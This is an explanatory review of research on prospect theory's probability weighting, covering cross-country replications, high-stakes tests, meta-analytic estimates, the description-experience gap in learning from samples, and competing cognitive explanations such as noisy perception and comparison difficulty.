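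People may also fall into distinct types. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) had participants choose between lotteries like those in Allais's problems, then used a statistical model to sort the participants into three types. They classified 38% as prospect theory types, whose choices depended mainly on probability weighting. An average curve can therefore describe a group well while describing only a minority of its members.

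### Nineteen countries

In 2019, Ruggeri and colleagues repeated most of the 1979 problems online with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They reported the results in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020). Every participant was given all 17 of the repeated problems, with the sums adjusted to household incomes in each country. The money was imaginary, as in 1979.

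In the combined sample, 15 of the 16 problems that had produced a significant majority in 1979 produced one again, in the same direction. Within individual countries, 81% of the results replicated. But 77% of the effects were smaller than in the original study. A third of the participants said they had heard of loss aversion, but this knowledge made little difference to their choices.

Ruggeri and colleagues also tested 13 contrasts between pairs of problems, such as a gamble on gains and the same gamble on losses. Ten of them replicated in every country. The three exceptions all concerned the reflection effect:

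- The contrast between Problems 4 and 4', where the chances are 20% and 25%, replicated in only three of the 19 countries. People split almost evenly in both problems, so there was no preference to reverse.
- The contrast between Problems 8 and 8', where the chances are 0.1% and 0.2%, replicated in 16 countries.
- The contrast between a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000, each against a sure 5, replicated in 12 countries.

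The last of these is the most direct test of the fourfold pattern for unlikely outcomes. The pattern held in the combined sample, where most people took the long shot for gains but accepted the small sure loss, but it was not significant among the quarter of participants recruited through a paid online platform. The contrasts involving likely outcomes (Problems 3 and 3', and Problems 7 and 7') replicated everywhere. So people's caution about likely gains and gambling on likely losses are more dependable than their attitudes to long shots.

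The sample was younger and better educated than the general population. The median age was 29, and two thirds were university educated. No demographic characteristic consistently predicted people's choices within the sample.

### Do higher stakes remove the pattern?

Laboratory prizes are usually small compared with participants' incomes, so participants may not think hard about their choices. Kachelmeier and Shehata (1992) addressed this in *Examining Risk Preferences under High Monetary Incentives* by running experiments in China, where they could afford prizes that were very large by local standards. In the highest-paid sessions, master's students in Beijing earned three times their normal monthly income in two hours.

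The students stated the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble, under rules that rewarded honest answers. Risk seeking was slightly stronger when the prizes were smaller, but even at the highest stakes, the average price for a 5% chance of a prize was three times its expected value. The American students valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, or 2.8 times its expected value.

The Beijing results do not support the rest of the pattern as clearly. Kachelmeier and Shehata found little risk aversion for moderate and high chances of winning. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the method, because people tend to ask more for something they are selling than it appears to be worth to them when they choose between it and sure amounts. Kachelmeier and Shehata got very different results when they asked people to buy gambles instead of selling them, which supports that explanation. But the high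 selling prices may also have inflated the apparent value of the 5% gambles.

Paying people according to their choices also seems to matter less than economists once assumed. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave four standard risk tasks to private investors, professional investors and students, and found no significant difference between those with real payments and those without. In Enke, Gneezy and colleagues' *Cognitive Biases*, 1,236 students in Nairobi spent 40% longer on problems with very large rewards, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. Those problems tested reasoning, not probability weighting, so they are only indirect evidence that the fourfold pattern would persist with bigger prizes.

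### Doubts about losses

Some experiments with real payments have not found the expected pattern for losses. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, gave 100 choices each to 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students and played out one choice for each person. In some questions, participants first received a sum of money, then faced gambles described as losses from it. MBA students faced possible losses of up to $500.

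Most participants treated these losses as smaller gains. When offered $70 and then a gamble that could take away $35 of it, they behaved as if they were choosing between ending with $70 and ending with $35.

Harrison and Swarthout found that a model like Quiggin's, which has no reference point, was the best single description of these choices. Prospect theory did better when participants had earned the money they stood to lose. People may find it easier to see a loss as a smaller gain when the experimenter gave them the money a few minutes earlier, so the overall result is weaker evidence about losses from someone's own savings.

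Balcombe and Fraser (2025), in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*, got a different result when they fitted a more flexible version of prospect theory. Their version lets people's attitudes differ between small and large sums, and lets their choices be noisier for losses than for gains. The weights for gains had the usual shape but were closer to the true probabilities than in 1992. The weights for losses were strongly opposite to the 1992 ones, meaning that people gave small chances of loss too little weight. If that result were typical, people would neglect unlikely losses instead of fearing them.

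It does not seem typical. In Imai and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis, studies that estimated weights for both gains and losses usually found somewhat less distortion for losses, but the average curve for losses still had the usual shape.

### What 812 estimates have in common

The estimates in the meta-analysis summarise the choices of about 52,000 people in 69 countries. Imai and colleagues describe the weighting curve with two numbers, which correspond to γ and δ in the linear-in-log-odds formula:

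- **Sensitivity** (γ) has an average of 0.68, with a 95% credible interval from 0.66 to 0.70. A value below 1 means likelihood insensitivity, a curve that is too flat in the middle.
- **Elevation** (δ) has an average of 0.98, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.02, so people on average are neither optimistic nor pessimistic about gambles.

With these averages, chances of 5%, 50% and 95% have weights of about .12, .49 and .88, compared with .13, .42 and .79 on the 1992 curve for gains. The average curve gives small chances similar weights but underweights large ones less. The value function, however, is more curved than in 1992. Its average exponent is .67 for gains and .71 for losses, and both were .88 in 1992.

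The sharper bend affects the fourfold pattern. If one person had all these average parameters, they would value a 5% chance of winning $100 at about $4, which is slightly risk averse. They would treat a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of about $5, which is risk neutral. Risk seeking for unlikely gains and risk aversion for unlikely losses would therefore both disappear. A 95% chance of winning $100 would be worth $82 and a 95% chance of losing $100 would be worth −$83, much as in 1992.

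This calculation is rough, because it combines averages from studies that used different formulas, and a typical person may not have all the average values at once. It also conflicts with the 19-country replication, in which most people preferred a 0.1% chance of 5,000 to a sure 5. But it points to the same weakness in how people's responses to unlikely outcomes are described.

**Method of measurement.** Estimates differ between studies partly because researchers ask the question in different ways. Of the study characteristics that Imai and colleagues recorded, the method was most strongly related to the estimates. Some experimenters have people make separate choices between two gambles, while others have them work down a list of sure amounts, as the students did in 1992. After allowing for other differences between studies, the lists produce a sensitivity 0.17 lower and a value function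 exponent 0.25 higher than separate choices do.

Those gaps are large enough to change whether people appear to like long shots. If the two methods lie equally far on either side of the overall averages, a 5% chance of $100 would be worth about $1 according to separate choices and about $9 according to a list. A 95% chance would be worth $83 and $81 respectively, so people would appear cautious about likely gains under either method.

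Differences between studies cannot prove that the method causes the gap, because researchers who use lists may also differ in other ways. However, Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Ranoua Bouchouicha and others that presented identical choices in both formats, and its results support a causal explanation. Prospect theory does not account for such an effect, because it treats weights as part of a person's preferences, which should not depend on the format. Confusion may produce some of the pattern. People in one experiment showed it even when valuing riskless amounts such as 10% of $25, although *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* attributes that result to a confusing design.

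Most of the variation between studies is unexplained. Study characteristics, including the method, the country, the kind of participant and whether the money was real, account for about half of the variation in the value function, but only 21.5% of the variation in sensitivity and 20.9% in elevation.

In the meta-analysis, studies with imaginary money found a sensitivity 0.11 lower than studies with real money, which means a more distorted curve. Hackethal and colleagues found that real payments make no difference, but they compared people doing the same tasks. The meta-analysis compared different studies, which often used larger sums when the money was imaginary.

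Selective publication does not seem to explain the average curve. If journals had favoured the familiar shape, less precise studies would tend to report lower sensitivity to probability. Imai and colleagues found no significant tendency in either direction after removing the most extreme 1% of estimates. With those estimates included, less precise studies tended to report higher sensitivity instead.

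### How much does the theory predict?

Ruggeri and colleagues calculated that prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices in their 13 contrasts, compared with 44% for expected utility theory. The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because people who answered by tossing coins would agree with prospect theory 75% of the time and with expected utility theory 50% of the time. Each contrast involves two problems with two options each, so there are four possible pairs of answers. Expected utility theory allows two of these pairs, and prospect theory, in some version, allows the same two and a third.

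Real participants' answers matched prospect theory more often than coin tosses would, and expected utility theory less often, so the evidence still favours prospect theory. By a stricter measure, 47% of answers were consistent with prospect theory but not with expected utility theory, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

Individuals rarely show every effect. In the 19-country data, the most common result was for a person to give the answers specific to prospect theory in five of 13 contrasts. In an earlier replication by Millroth and others, done in one country and mostly with people who had weak number skills, the most common result was two of nine, and nobody showed all nine.

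The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. Imai and colleagues estimate a 99.2% probability that people in a new study will be insufficiently sensitive to probabilities. But the middle half of the published sensitivity estimates runs from 0.55 to 0.83. With neutral elevation, a 5% chance has a weight of about .17 at the lower end of that range and .08 at the upper end. A forecast of how much people will pay for a long shot could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more, depending on which published estimate it uses.

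## Does the pattern hold when people learn the odds from experience?

In nearly all the experiments so far, experimenters told participants the odds. But someone deciding whether to back up a hard drive or cross a busy street has only past encounters to go on. Psychologists call a choice based on stated odds a decision from description, and one based on a person's own encounters a decision from experience.

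Whether people read the odds or learn them from experience matters most for rare events. People who read "a 5% chance" tend to overweight it, but people who learn the frequency by drawing samples often choose as if the chance were smaller than it is. Researchers call this the description-experience gap.

### Two buttons

In a 2003 experiment, the psychologists Greg Barron and Ido Erev had people choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons and paid them whatever came up. One button always paid 3, and the other paid 4 with an 80% chance. Across the trials, 63% chose the gamble, compared with 20% in Kahneman and Tversky's Problem 3, which stated the same odds. But Barron and Erev's participants also chose many times, which could have changed their behaviour by itself.

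Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, separated the two explanations by letting people sample for free before a single choice that counted. They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option, and each click drew one outcome at random from that option. This group could click as often as they liked before choosing an option to play at 2 US cents a point. In each group, 25 students answered each problem.

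| Option with the rare event | Alternative | Rare event | Chose the option in the first column: odds stated | Chose the option in the first column: odds sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | Winning nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | Winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 3 for sure | Losing 32 (10%) | 36% | 72% |
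| 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing 3 for sure | Losing nothing (20%) | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | Winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | Winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

Students who sampled chose the option with the rare event more often than those who read the odds when that event was unwelcome, and less often when it was welcome. The differences averaged 36 percentage points, and all but the one in the second row were statistically significant.

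Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, present the four problems with a sure option as a reversal of the fourfold pattern. The reversal is clearest in the two problems with 10% chances. Most samplers were risk averse for gains, choosing a sure 3 over a gamble worth 3.2 on average, and risk seeking for losses, choosing a gamble that loses 3.2 on average over a sure loss of 3. The other two problems are weaker evidence, since someone who cared only about expected value would also take an 80% chance of 4 over a sure 3.

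### Rare events that never turn up

The simplest explanation for the gap is that people stop sampling too soon. The students drew a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times from each option.

If an event has a 5% chance of appearing on each draw, the chance of never seeing it in ten draws is .95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table gives the chance of never seeing an event for other numbers of draws.

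| Chance of the event | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |

It takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a 5% event even once.

Small samples can make people appear to underweight rare outcomes even when they weight everything they see correctly. Suppose 100 people each draw ten times from a gamble with a 5% chance of $100, then choose between that gamble and a sure $4. About 60 of them never see the $100, so the gamble looks worthless and they take the $4. The other 40 see it at least once, so the gamble seems worth $10 or more and they choose it. The gamble is actually worth $5, so all 100 would have chosen it if they had known the odds and cared only about the average payoff. An observer would conclude that most of them underweighted the 5% chance.

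The samples in this example are correct on average, but many people see the event a little too rarely and a few see it much too often.

In the 2004 experiment, 18 of the 25 students who sampled the option with a 10% chance of 32 never saw the 32. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied, and this affected their choices. When a desirable rare event turned up less often than expected, 23% chose the option that offered it, compared with 58% when it turned up at least as often as expected.

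The students' samples were more lopsided than chance would usually produce. In the two problems with an 80% chance of winning or losing 4, 49 of the 50 students saw the 20% outcome in less than a fifth of their draws. With random draws, that should happen to at most about two thirds of people who draw twice or more. The experiment therefore probably overstates the usual size of the gap.

### Recent draws

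People may also rely more on what they saw last. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws from each option into an earlier and a later half, and checked how often the student chose the option with the higher average in each half. The later half predicted 75% of choices and the earlier half 59%. Relying more on recent draws would lead people to neglect rare events even in a long sample, because a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws.

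Those percentages could also arise because people stop sampling as soon as one option looks clearly better. Their final draws would then agree with their choice even if every draw counted equally. Wulff and colleagues found that the effect of recent draws depended on whether people could decide when to stop, which fits this explanation.

According to *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev found in 2015 that when people chose repeatedly, they became less sensitive to a rare event just after it happened, with a low point about three trials later. Their sensitivity then rose to a peak 12 to 15 trials after the event, as if they thought it was due again.

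### How large is the gap?

Wulff and colleagues combined 80 data sets, in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices after sampling, and compared them with about 31,000 choices with stated odds. They measured the gap in two ways:

- One measure checks whether people choose the option with the rare event as though they gave that event too little weight. Samplers did so 9.7 percentage points more often than people who read the odds.
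- The other measure checks whether choices match those that cumulative prospect theory implies with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters. Samplers' choices matched 13.4 points less often.

The type of choice made the biggest difference. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount. When both options were gambles, it nearly disappeared on the first measure and shrank considerably on the second. But two studies contributed more than half of the choices between two gambles, so that result depends heavily on their designs.

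When one option was certain, the gap was also larger for rarer events. It shrank as people worked through more problems, but paying them according to their choices made no detectable difference. People in these studies drew a median of 20 times per problem, and in 36% of cases they never saw at least one possible outcome.

*Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* found that the gap occurs with equally likely outcomes, such as a coin toss, as well as rare ones. Missing a rare event cannot explain the gap when the outcomes are equally likely.

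### When the samples match the odds

If incomplete samples fully explained the gap, it should disappear when people see each outcome as often as the odds imply. To test this, some experimenters made participants draw a large fixed number of times, such as 100. Others rigged the draws to match the true frequencies, or showed a second group a written description of exactly what the first group had sampled. In the studies that Wulff and colleagues list, the remaining gap ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points and averaged 14.8.

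These methods have drawbacks. If someone never draws the 32, the matching description offers a choice between nothing for sure and 3 for sure, and anyone will take the 3. Wulff and colleagues therefore searched the existing data for cases in which people happened to draw samples within a tenth of the true probability. These made up 8.9% of cases, and a gap remained in five of the six problems that had enough of them.

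This shows that people who sample and people who read the odds can choose differently even with the same information, but not that samplers underweight small chances. Imai and colleagues, whose meta-analysis covered only stated odds, note that many studies of sampled choices have found the reverse of the usual weighting curve, with small chances underweighted and large ones overweighted. But small samples push the frequencies people see towards 0 and 1, so a curve fitted to the true odds can have that shape even if people don't distort the frequencies they saw.

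Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, had participants draw every outcome without replacement, so the frequencies they saw matched the true odds exactly. The usual weighting curve was less pronounced than when people only read the odds, but it did not reverse. People still gave small chances too much weight.

Sampling may even improve some decisions. In the two laboratory studies in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, people who chose from samples responded more to how confident they could be that one option was better, and had higher expected earnings, than people who knew the exact odds.

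### Why a second gamble changes the result

In *Explaining Variation in the Description-Experience Gap*, Heilprin (2026) tries to explain why the gap can vanish or reverse when both options are gambles. Heilprin proposes that people who learn from experience recall a few outcomes from each option and choose the option whose outcomes look better. Their choices would therefore depend mostly on common outcomes, which can look like underweighting or overweighting of the rare outcome, depending on the alternative.

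Suppose Frank remembers one draw from each option and picks the option whose draw was higher. Gamble A has a 10% chance of paying 32 and otherwise pays 2, so it is worth 5 on average.

- Against a sure 5, Frank chooses A only if he remembers the 32, which happens 10% of the time. He seems to neglect the rare prize.
- Against a 25% chance of 20, which is also worth 5 on average, Frank chooses A whenever he remembers drawing nothing from the other gamble. That happens 75% of the time. He also chooses A in the 2.5% of cases when he remembers both the 20 and the 32. He now takes A about 78% of the time and seems to be strongly attracted to the rare prize.

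Frank usually remembers the 2 in both cases, and the 32 has little effect on his choice. Heilprin tested the account in two preregistered experiments with 674 participants and a reanalysis of 29 studies. The account correctly predicted the direction of the gap throughout.

### Samples on top of a full description

Ryan Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider (2024) gave participants a full description of each option and also showed them samples drawn from it. The samples added nothing that participants could not already work out from the description. Yet Imai and colleagues report that, in this study, likelihood insensitivity (the flat middle of the weighting curve) disappeared and choices were broadly in line with traditional economic theory.

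If the curve reflected only a settled attitude towards known odds, redundant samples should have made no difference. The result fits theories in which the curve comes from noisy perception of probabilities, since seeing the draws could make a stated number easier to grasp. It also goes further than the result of Aydogan and Gao, whose participants saw perfectly accurate samples but still showed a weaker form of the usual curve. Vieider is an author of both the experiment and the meta-analysis that reports it, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

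### Announced risks and risks never met

In daily life, people often learn about rare risks in only one of these ways. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who looked it up at the time would have read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors could read the same figures, but they had also seen years of vaccinations, almost all of which went well.

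A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure afterwards. If parents give too much weight to a risk they have been told about, and doctors give too little to one they have never seen happen, the two may disagree about the vaccine while accepting the same statistics. A homeowner who has heard a flood warning may disagree for the same reason with a neighbour who has lived on the same street for thirty years without a flood.

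Experience can also make a rare event seem too likely. A doctor who has seen one seizure among those 1,000 children has observed the side effect at 14 times its true rate, and may fear it more than a parent who has only read the rate.

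## What mental process could produce the curve?

The weighting curve describes how stated chances affect choices, but it does not explain why someone who reads "5%" should act as though the chance were larger. Psychologists and economists have proposed several mental processes that could have this effect. Some could work together, but they lead to different predictions about what should flatten, steepen or reverse the curve.

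### Diminishing sensitivity

Tversky and Kahneman explain the curve by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that people react less to a change in a chance the further that chance is from impossibility or certainty. This fits a finding on perception, cited by Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, that people are better at telling which of two fractions is larger when both are near 0, or both near 1, than when both are near one half. But diminishing sensitivity doesn't explain why people react this way. In its simple form, it also implies that the decision weight depends only on the stated chance, so the curve should be the same however confusing the gamble is, whatever chances a person has met before, and however an experimenter asks for the gamble's value.

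### A noisy reading and a sensible correction

Other explanations start from errors in how people perceive probabilities. Suppose Grace reads that a gamble has a 5% chance of paying $100. The printed number is exact, but her impression of how big a 5% chance is may vary from one moment to the next. If she has some idea of the chances gambles usually offer, she can make her estimates more accurate on average by moving each impression part of the way towards those usual chances.

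Woodford (2025), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Choice under Risk*, works out how this affects the curve. He assumes that the error affects a chance's log-odds, the logarithm of its odds. Suppose Grace expects chances centred on even odds, which have log-odds of 0, and her best correction keeps 68% of a chance's distance from 0.

1. A 5% chance has odds of 1 to 19, so its log-odds are ln(1/19) = −2.94.
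2. Keeping 68% of that distance leaves −2.94 × .68 = −2.00.
3. Log-odds of −2.00 mean odds of about 1 to 7.4, or a chance of about 12%.

In the same way, she treats 95% as about 88%, and she leaves 50% unchanged. The correction produces the linear-in-log-odds curve with γ = .68, which is also the average sensitivity in Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis.

How much of the distance she should keep depends on how noisy her impressions are. The share is

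σ² / (σ² + ν²)

where σ² is the variance of the log-odds she expects to meet and ν² is the variance of the error. She keeps 68% if the error variance is a little under half the expected variance. With no error she keeps everything, and the curve becomes a straight line. (Woodford's full formula adds a further pull towards the middle, which comes from converting uncertain log-odds back into a probability.)

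Someone who makes this correction, and otherwise cares only about the average payoff, will make several of the majority choices from 1979:

- In Problem 3, she treats the 80% chance as 72%, so an 80% chance of 4,000 seems worth about 2,880 and she takes the sure 3,000. In Problem 3', the gamble seems to cost only 2,880, so she prefers it to a sure loss of 3,000.
- In Problem 4, she treats chances of 25% and 20% as 32% and 28%. The chance of 3,000 seems worth about 960 and the chance of 4,000 about 1,120, so she takes the chance of 4,000.

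The correction for noisy probabilities predicts the wrong choice in Problem 7. It turns 90% into 82% and 45% into 47%, so a 45% chance of 6,000 seems worth about 2,800 and a 90% chance of 3,000 about 2,450. But 86% of people chose the 90% chance of 3,000. Noise in probabilities therefore cannot explain all the choices by itself.

In this account, the point where the curve crosses the diagonal depends on the chances a person expects. If Grace expected chances of around 20%, her curve would cross at 20%, and she would treat 5% as 8% and 50% as 39%. Woodford suggests that the usual crossing point is below 50% because small chances are more common than large ones. He cites a 2012 paper by the psychologists Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney, who fitted the same type of curve to people's estimates of how often each letter appears in English. That curve crossed at 4.4%, close to the 3.8% each letter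 would have if all 26 were equally common. The curve they fitted to the 1992 decision weights had a slope of .60 and crossed at 40%.

Noisy perception blurs the distinction between giving a chance too much weight and misjudging how big it is. If someone asked Grace for the probability, she would say 5%, so she has no false belief in the ordinary sense. But her valuation uses an estimate of the chance that is too high, so she can overvalue long shots without any special liking for them. People also show similar patterns when they judge proportions of dots and when they value riskless sums, though economists dispute what the riskless results mean.

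### Do less certain people have flatter curves?

If noise flattens the curve, people who are less sure of their answers should have flatter curves. Enke and Graeber (2019) tested this in *Cognitive Uncertainty*. Participants valued a gamble using a list of guaranteed amounts, then showed how sure they were by moving a slider to complete the sentence "I am certain that the lottery is worth between x and y to me". About half the time, the range they gave was wider than the list's $1 steps.

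Participants who gave wider ranges had flatter curves. Participants also reacted less to probability in the decisions they felt less sure about. In the version published in 2023, which Woodford reproduces, the slope of a straight line through the answers was .65 for people who reported no uncertainty and .34 for those who reported the most.

This correlation could have another cause, such as a lack of interest in the task. Enke and Graeber therefore made some gambles harder to think about. For example, instead of stating a 10% chance, they told people that the chance would be a random number between 0% and 20%. This raised reported uncertainty and flattened the curve.

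They also tested what people's answers move towards. In their theory, someone with nothing else to go on starts by treating every possible outcome as equally likely, so each gets a 50% chance when there are two outcomes and 10% when there are ten. When they rewrote two-outcome gambles as ten-outcome gambles with the same payoffs, the whole curve dropped, and it dropped more for decisions people were unsure about. If uncertain people were answering at random, the new wording should have made no difference.

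People reported the most uncertainty for middling chances and less near 0 and 1, which would explain why the curve is flattest in the middle. But even people who reported no uncertainty had a slope of .65, where 1 would mean full sensitivity. They may not notice all the noise in their own thinking, or something other than noise may also flatten the curve.

### Why bids vary with the stakes

Khaw and colleagues studied noise in people's impressions of both prizes and chances. They asked 28 Columbia students to bid for gambles with prizes or losses between $5.55 and $22.20 and chances between 5% and 95%. Each student bid on each gamble eight times, and one bid counted for real money under rules that rewarded honest bidding.

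The fourfold pattern appeared at every stake size, but bids did not rise in proportion to the prize. For a 20% chance, students bid more than the expected value when the prize was small and less when it was large. This effect of prize size was strongest for the smallest chances, where students' repeated bids also varied the most. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas cannot produce it, because they imply that doubling a gamble's prize doubles its certainty equivalent.

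Noise could explain it if people also pull their impressions of prizes towards a typical prize. Suppose the typical prize is $11.10, and Grace's impression of any other prize keeps 80% of its distance from $11.10 on a logarithmic scale. She then treats $22.20 as about $19.30 and $5.55 as about $6.40, so she bids too little for large prizes and too much for small ones. Khaw and colleagues argue that people have good reason to attend less to prizes they will probably not win, which would explain why the effect is strongest for small chances.

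The same adjustment could solve Problem 7. If Grace treats a prize of 6,000 as only 1.74 times as large as 3,000, the 90% chance of 3,000 narrowly becomes the better option. Her choices in Problems 3 and 4 do not change.

The noise model fitted the students' bids better than five versions of prospect theory did, including bids that Khaw and colleagues had not used to fit it. Removing the noise in probabilities worsened the fit far more than removing the noise in prizes. This is good evidence that noise affects the bids of a typical student in this experiment, but the sample was small and the largest prize was $22.20.

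### Do people adapt to the chances they expect?

In *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, Frydman and Jin (2023) propose that people's perception of probabilities adapts to the ones they usually encounter. Their theory draws on efficient coding, a principle from neuroscience that a brain with limited capacity devotes more of that capacity to telling common values apart.

Their model represents this capacity as a set of units that are either on or off. The average share of units that switch on for a chance p is

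sin²(πF(p)/2)

where F(p) is the share of chances that the person expects to be p or lower. With ten units, someone who mostly expects middling chances has about 3.9 more units on for a 55% chance than for a 45% chance. Someone who mostly expects chances near 0 and 1 has only about 0.8 more on, and can easily confuse the two.

An online experiment tested the theory with 750 people, 532 of whom passed checks on their understanding and attention and were included in the analysis. Participants practised by valuing 30 gambles that each offered some chance of $25. Some saw mostly middling chances, and others saw mostly chances near 0% or 100%. Both groups then valued the same six gambles, with chances between 38% and 62%.

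Each extra percentage point of probability raised valuations by $0.30 among people used to middling chances, but by only $0.18 among people used to extreme ones. An extra point adds $0.25 to the average payoff, so the first group's curve was steeper in the middle than the true probabilities. In a similar test with chances between 11% and 31%, each extra point added about $0.15 for people used to small chances and $0.05 for people used to middling ones. For large chances, the difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. An earlier version with 600 people found the effect in all three ranges.

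Frydman and Jin also asked participants halfway through practice which chances they expected to see next. People who expected chances in a certain range reacted more to differences within that range when they valued gambles about 15 rounds later.

These results are hard to explain if practice changes only the value that people pull their impressions towards. Someone used to middling chances would then move every impression closer to the middle, which would make the curve flatter there, not steeper. The experiment is weaker evidence about why people overweight small chances, because participants valued an 11% chance of $25 at slightly less than its expected value. They overweighted it only if their value function was curved.

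### Sharper perception near 0 and 1

*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) separates how precisely people perceive a chance from what they expect it to be. In this account, people form a noisy impression of the chance, which is most precise near 0 and 1, and combine it with their expectations into a best guess, following Bayes' rule for updating beliefs.

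They show that three effects contribute to the distortion:

- Guesses near 0 or 1 move inwards, because a chance cannot be below 0 or above 1.
- Guesses move away from the regions where perception is most precise.
- Guesses move towards the chances that people expect most.

The second effect shows up with a 5% chance, which has log-odds of −2.94. A downward error of 1 in the log-odds turns it into about 2%, and an upward error of 1 turns it into 12.5%. Because the upward error changes the probability more, the best guess is above 5%.

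They tested the account on three existing datasets, in which 86 people judged the share of coloured dots in a display, 75 people priced gambles and 153 people chose between gambles. They fitted the model without assuming where perception is most precise, and in all three datasets the estimated precision was highest near 0 and 1. This flexible model predicted data held back from the fitting better than fixed weighting curves, models with equal precision everywhere and, in the dot task, models in which precision depends on what people expect to see.

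A related account gives boundaries a larger role. Suppose Grace's impression of a chance can be wrong by up to five points in either direction. If her impression is 2%, the true chance must be between 0 and 7%, so her best guess is the midpoint, 3.5%. If her impression is 48% and she knows that the chance is at most 50%, it must be between 43% and 50%, so her best guess is 46.5%.

In *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions in Noisy Inference*, Bedi, de Hollander and Ruff (2025) created boundaries by telling people the range in which a chance lay. A boundary at 50% lowered valuations just below it and raised them just above, so the curve had two waves instead of one. They found similar effects with boundaries at 34% and 66%, both for gambles and for judgments of proportions. Harder fractions increased the distortion, and people's answers varied less near a boundary. Tong and colleagues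 object that boundaries alone would distort chances most at the very ends of the scale, whereas the weighting curve has no distortion there because it returns to 0 and 1.

Studies conflict on how practice changes the curve. In an experiment by Tong and colleagues, 26 people estimated the share of coloured dots in displays where it was usually close to one of two values. Their estimates moved towards the nearer value, which makes the curve flatter around it. Frydman and Jin instead found a steeper curve around familiar chances.

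One group judged dots, while the other valued gambles. Tong and colleagues suggest that people's expectations change quickly but the precision of their perception changes slowly. This suggestion doesn't explain why 30 practice gambles were enough to make the curve steeper in the other experiment.

### The difficulty of comparing a gamble with a price

The curve may also come from the way experimenters ask for values. A 5% chance of $100 is clearly worth more than nothing and less than $100, but it is hard to compare with any sum in between. In a model by the economists Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang, a person who is unsure which sum is right tends to answer too close to the middle of this range. The person therefore overvalues a 5% chance and undervalues a 95% chance, even if their direct choices between gambles show no distortion.

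*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) points out that the pattern should reverse if people answer with a chance instead of a dollar amount. Suppose Grace has to say what chance of $100 is as good as a sure $5. She again answers too close to the middle, perhaps 12%. Valuing a 12% chance of $100 at only $5 makes her seem to give small chances too little weight.

In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) tested how much the format matters by asking 252 online participants to value pairs of gambles with equal expected values, such as a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. The table shows which gamble most participants valued more highly. In the first column, the riskier gamble is a long shot. In the second, the two gambles are similar, such as an 18% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $27.

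| How participants stated the value | Riskier gamble is a long shot | Gambles are similar |
|---|---|---|
| As a sum with a 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| As a sum with a 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| As a chance of $30 | Safer | Riskier |
| As a chance of $40 | Safer | Safer |

Someone with stable preferences should rank the two gambles the same way in every format, but each one produced a different pattern. Whenever the majority preference differed between two formats, at least half of the participants contradicted themselves.

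This is a problem for the usual measurements of the curve, including those from 1992, which rely on sure amounts. Shubatt and Yang argue that differences between valuations are still informative if the comparisons are equally difficult. By that standard, McGranaghan and colleagues' paired valuations and Bernheim and Sprenger's test of rank remain useful. Shubatt and Yang also acknowledge that difficulty combined with expected utility theory does not explain every feature of the data.

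### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

In their simplest forms, the accounts make different predictions about two changes to an experiment.

| Explanation | People get used to chances near 50% | People answer with a chance instead of a sum |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity | Same curve | Same curve |
| Noisy reading, precision fixed | Flatter near 50% | Same curve |
| Efficient coding | Steeper near 50% | Same curve |
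| Difficulty of comparison | Same curve | Reversed curve |

Asking Grace what chance of $100 she would accept in place of a sure $5 can distinguish probability weighting from difficulty of comparison. If she treats 5% as 12%, she should treat about 1.3% as 5%, and so accept a 1.3% chance of $100. If the difficulty of comparing the options is responsible, her answer should be above 5%. The reversals in Shubatt and Yang's experiment suggest that difficulty is the main influence on answers of this kind.

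People choosing directly between gambles don't have to name a price, so their choices can show whether pricing is the only cause of the curve. Imai and colleagues found that the curve is less pronounced in such choices, but it does not disappear. Tong and colleagues also found the usual distortion in their choice data.

To resolve the conflict over practice, researchers could have the same people value gambles and judge dots after seeing the same set of chances. If the curve became steeper around familiar chances in one task but flatter there in the other, the two tasks would probably depend on different processes. Repeating the experiment over several days would test whether the precision of perception adapts slowly.

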